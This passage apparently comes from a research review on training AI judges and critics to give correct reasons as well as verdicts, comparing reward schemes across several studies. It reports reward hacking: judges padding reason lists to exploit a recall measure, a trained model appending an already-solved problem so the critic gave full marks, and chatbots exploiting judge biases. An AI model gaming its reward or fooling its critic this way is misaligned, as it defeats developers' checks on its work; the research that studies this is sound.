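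This formula rewards a judge for putting its best reasons first, but it does not penalize false reasons at the end of the list. The judge in the example could add ten more false reasons there and still score 0.67. The researchers limit the length of the list when testing judges but not when training them. RM-NLHF avoids this weakness by using F1, which falls as a judge adds unmatched reasons. Its researchers report that rewarding recall alone tended to encourage judges to exploit the measure.

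#### A bonus for good reasons

RM-NLHF is more lenient, because it adds a bonus for good reasons instead of withholding the reward for bad ones. A judge gets 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right choice with a poor critique, and 1 + λ for a right choice with a good one, where λ is at most 1.

Across seven preference benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 61.6% without the bonus. Wang and colleagues give its average with the bonus as 64.8%, but the seven scores they list average 63.4%, so the gain seems to be about 1.9 points instead of 3.2. The judge scored higher with the bonus on every benchmark.

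Rewarding reasons without regard to the verdict works less well. When the RM-NLHF researchers gave the bonus for reasons even if the choice was wrong, the average fell to 62.8%. The MetaJudge researchers rewarded reasons alone, and their model began giving verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

#### Vulnerability detection

In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) compared four rewards for training Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on software vulnerabilities. The simplest gave +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The others depended on naming the right type of weakness, explaining the right root cause, or satisfying a checklist written for the individual vulnerability. They found that the verdict-only reward led to reward hacking, in which a model earns more reward without getting better at the intended task. Rewarding the root cause was more reliable, and the checklists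 made training more efficient but took more work to produce.

A separate experiment by Li and colleagues shows that how the explanations are produced also matters when a critic learns by imitation. They had DeepSeek-R1 write one set of explanations after telling it about the vulnerability. For another set, it analysed the code unaided, and they kept only the analyses that identified the true root cause. A model trained on the unaided analyses judged both the vulnerable and the patched code correctly about three times as often as a model trained on the other set. That second model tended to name vulnerabilities that weren't in the code, apparently because it had learned from explanations based on information it would never receive.

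Critics rewarded for their reasons did better in all the comparisons, but they also learned from expert analyses, human comments or a stronger model's explanations, while the others saw only labels. Some of the benefit may come from this extra information. That doesn't weaken the evidence that verdict-only training can do harm, because some critics in the R-Align and MetaJudge experiments gave worse reasons after such training than before it.

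### Training other models with these critics

A critic's main use may be to reward another model. Lai and colleagues tested this use with RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two judges that were about equally accurate, although RRM-32B gave wrong reasons more often. They used each judge to train a chatbot based on Qwen3-8B. The judge compared each of the chatbot's replies with a reply from another model, and the chatbot received +1 if the judge preferred its reply and −1 otherwise. They also penalised replies that were much longer than the reference.

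Both chatbots earned steadily more reward. On separate tests of science, coding, instruction-following and general ability, the one trained on rewards from Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the scores of the one trained on rewards from RRM-32B collapsed.

The chatbots never saw the judges' explanations, so bad reasons could affect them only through bad verdicts. For example, if a judge prefers bulleted lists, a chatbot can learn to put bullets everywhere, and the preference then no longer separates good replies from bad ones. A wrong reason can therefore be an early sign that a judge's verdicts will fail when the replies change.

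Two judges aren't enough to show that this is what happened. They also differed in size and training, and Qwen3-14B belongs to the same family as the chatbot. Any of these differences, or a bias that the explanations didn't reveal, could have caused the collapse. The judges were equally accurate on benchmark pairs, but they may not have been on the chatbot's replies.

A better-controlled test used the judges from the R-Align training experiment, which started from the same models and differed only in their rewards. The chatbot averaged 53.9 on eight tests before training, and afterwards it averaged:

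| Judge used for training | Untrained judge | Verdict reward | Verdict and reason reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

Training the judge on verdicts alone made almost no difference to the chatbot, while rewarding the judge's reasons added about two points. The chatbot improved on six of the eight tests with each size of judge, though with the smaller judge it got worse at following precise instructions. These differences are far smaller than the collapse under RRM-32B.

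Lai and colleagues also correlated the chatbots' averages with the judges' scores on HelpSteer3. The correlation was 0.37 for accuracy and 0.95 for the Fidelity Score, which requires a right choice and a right reason. The low correlation for accuracy depends heavily on RRM-32B, so it is weak evidence that accuracy is nearly useless for choosing a judge. Among the six judges in the table, the correlations are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the Fidelity Score, and with so few judges this difference means little.

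Two other controlled tests favour rewarding reasons. In the MetaJudge study, a chatbot trained with the reason-rewarded judge scored 69.1% on creative writing, against 62.0% for one trained with the verdict-only judge. Its lead on difficult general prompts was smaller (21.2% against 19.1%), and the error ranges overlapped. In the RM-NLHF study, four outside models compared replies from its two chatbots. On average, they preferred the reason-rewarded version 52% of the time and the other 39%, with the rest ties. The reason-rewarded version's replies were shorter, so length doesn't explain the preference.

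Having a critic write reasons may help even without a reward for them. Rahman and colleagues trained other models using two versions of their step-labelling critic, one that explained its labels and one that didn't. The version that explained its labels scored slightly lower on a benchmark for locating errors, but models trained with it averaged 41.1% on three mathematics tests, against 34.0% for models trained with the other version. In the paper's main results, which cover six tests, the gap was smaller (47.4% against 44.1%).

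The critic could still be manipulated even when it wrote out its reasons. In early runs, the model being trained learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The critic assessed the appended solution and gave it full marks, while the model's accuracy on the real problems fell almost to zero. Rahman and colleagues prevented this with strict rules about the format of answers.

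### When a verdict is enough

A wrong reason does no harm when a critic is used only to discard flawed answers, which is the use Nie and colleagues had in mind for OSVerify. Someone using a critic this way could reasonably argue that developers should measure its verdicts carefully and ignore its reasons.

NVIDIA's Olympiad system shows how useful verdicts can be. It accepted a proof only if all 16 judgments from two models gave it full marks. Moshkov and colleagues tested this rule on 300 proofs, using a separate jury of three models to decide which were correct. The rule accepted only 1.1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81.3% of the correct ones. The system could tolerate these wrong rejections because it could still revise a rejected proof, whereas accepting a bad proof ended the search for a better one. It scored 30 of 42 points at the Olympiad, one more than the gold-medal cutoff.

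This supports using verdicts as a filter, but not training on verdicts alone, since one of the two models had also learned from examples that assessed critiques. The system also relied on explanations, using written critiques to guide revisions of rejected proofs. Agreement among critics does not guarantee a correct verdict, since both the system's own critics and the separate jury overrated its proofs for two problems, to which the official graders gave only one point each.

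The RM-NLHF study tests the objection more directly. Its two judges each picked the best of several answers from the same model, and their explanations played no further part. The table shows how the chosen answers scored on mathematics (MATH-500), programming (HumanEval+) and general requests (Arena-Hard):

| Answers to choose from | Judge's reward | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
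| 1 | No judge | 62.9% | 77.1% | 3.4% |
| 2 | Verdict | 63.7% | 76.3% | 3.7% |
| 2 | Verdict and reason | 64.9% | 77.0% | 3.6% |
| 4 | Verdict | 65.5% | 75.8% | 3.9% |
| 4 | Verdict and reason | 66.8% | 81.0% | 3.9% |
| 8 | Verdict | 66.0% | 75.0% | 4.3% |
| 8 | Verdict and reason | 67.6% | 86.0% | 4.6% |

For general requests, the objection holds up well, since the two judges filtered answers about equally well. In mathematics, the verdict-only judge also improved on having no judge, and was only slightly behind the judge rewarded for reasons. But in programming, its choices were worse than taking a single answer, and they got worse as it had more answers to choose from. With eight answers, it was 11 points behind the other judge.

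The verdict-only judge probably favoured some feature of programs that had little to do with whether they worked. With more programs to choose from, it was more likely to find one that had the feature but failed the tests. Training a model against a judge selects for such features far more strongly, because the model can learn to produce whatever the judge favours.

A verdict alone is therefore most likely to be enough when a developer has measured the critic's error rates on the kind of answers it will filter, and isn't using the critic to choose the best of many answers or to train the model that writes them. Even then, rewarding the critic's reasons during training may produce a better filter, as it did for Kong and colleagues' proof critic.

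The objection fails if anyone uses the explanation. In a final RM-NLHF experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro revised programs using each judge's critiques. The revised programs passed 87.2% of the time with critiques from the reason-rewarded judge and 82.3% with those from the verdict-only judge. Both judges had critiqued the same two candidates, so the difference came from what they wrote.
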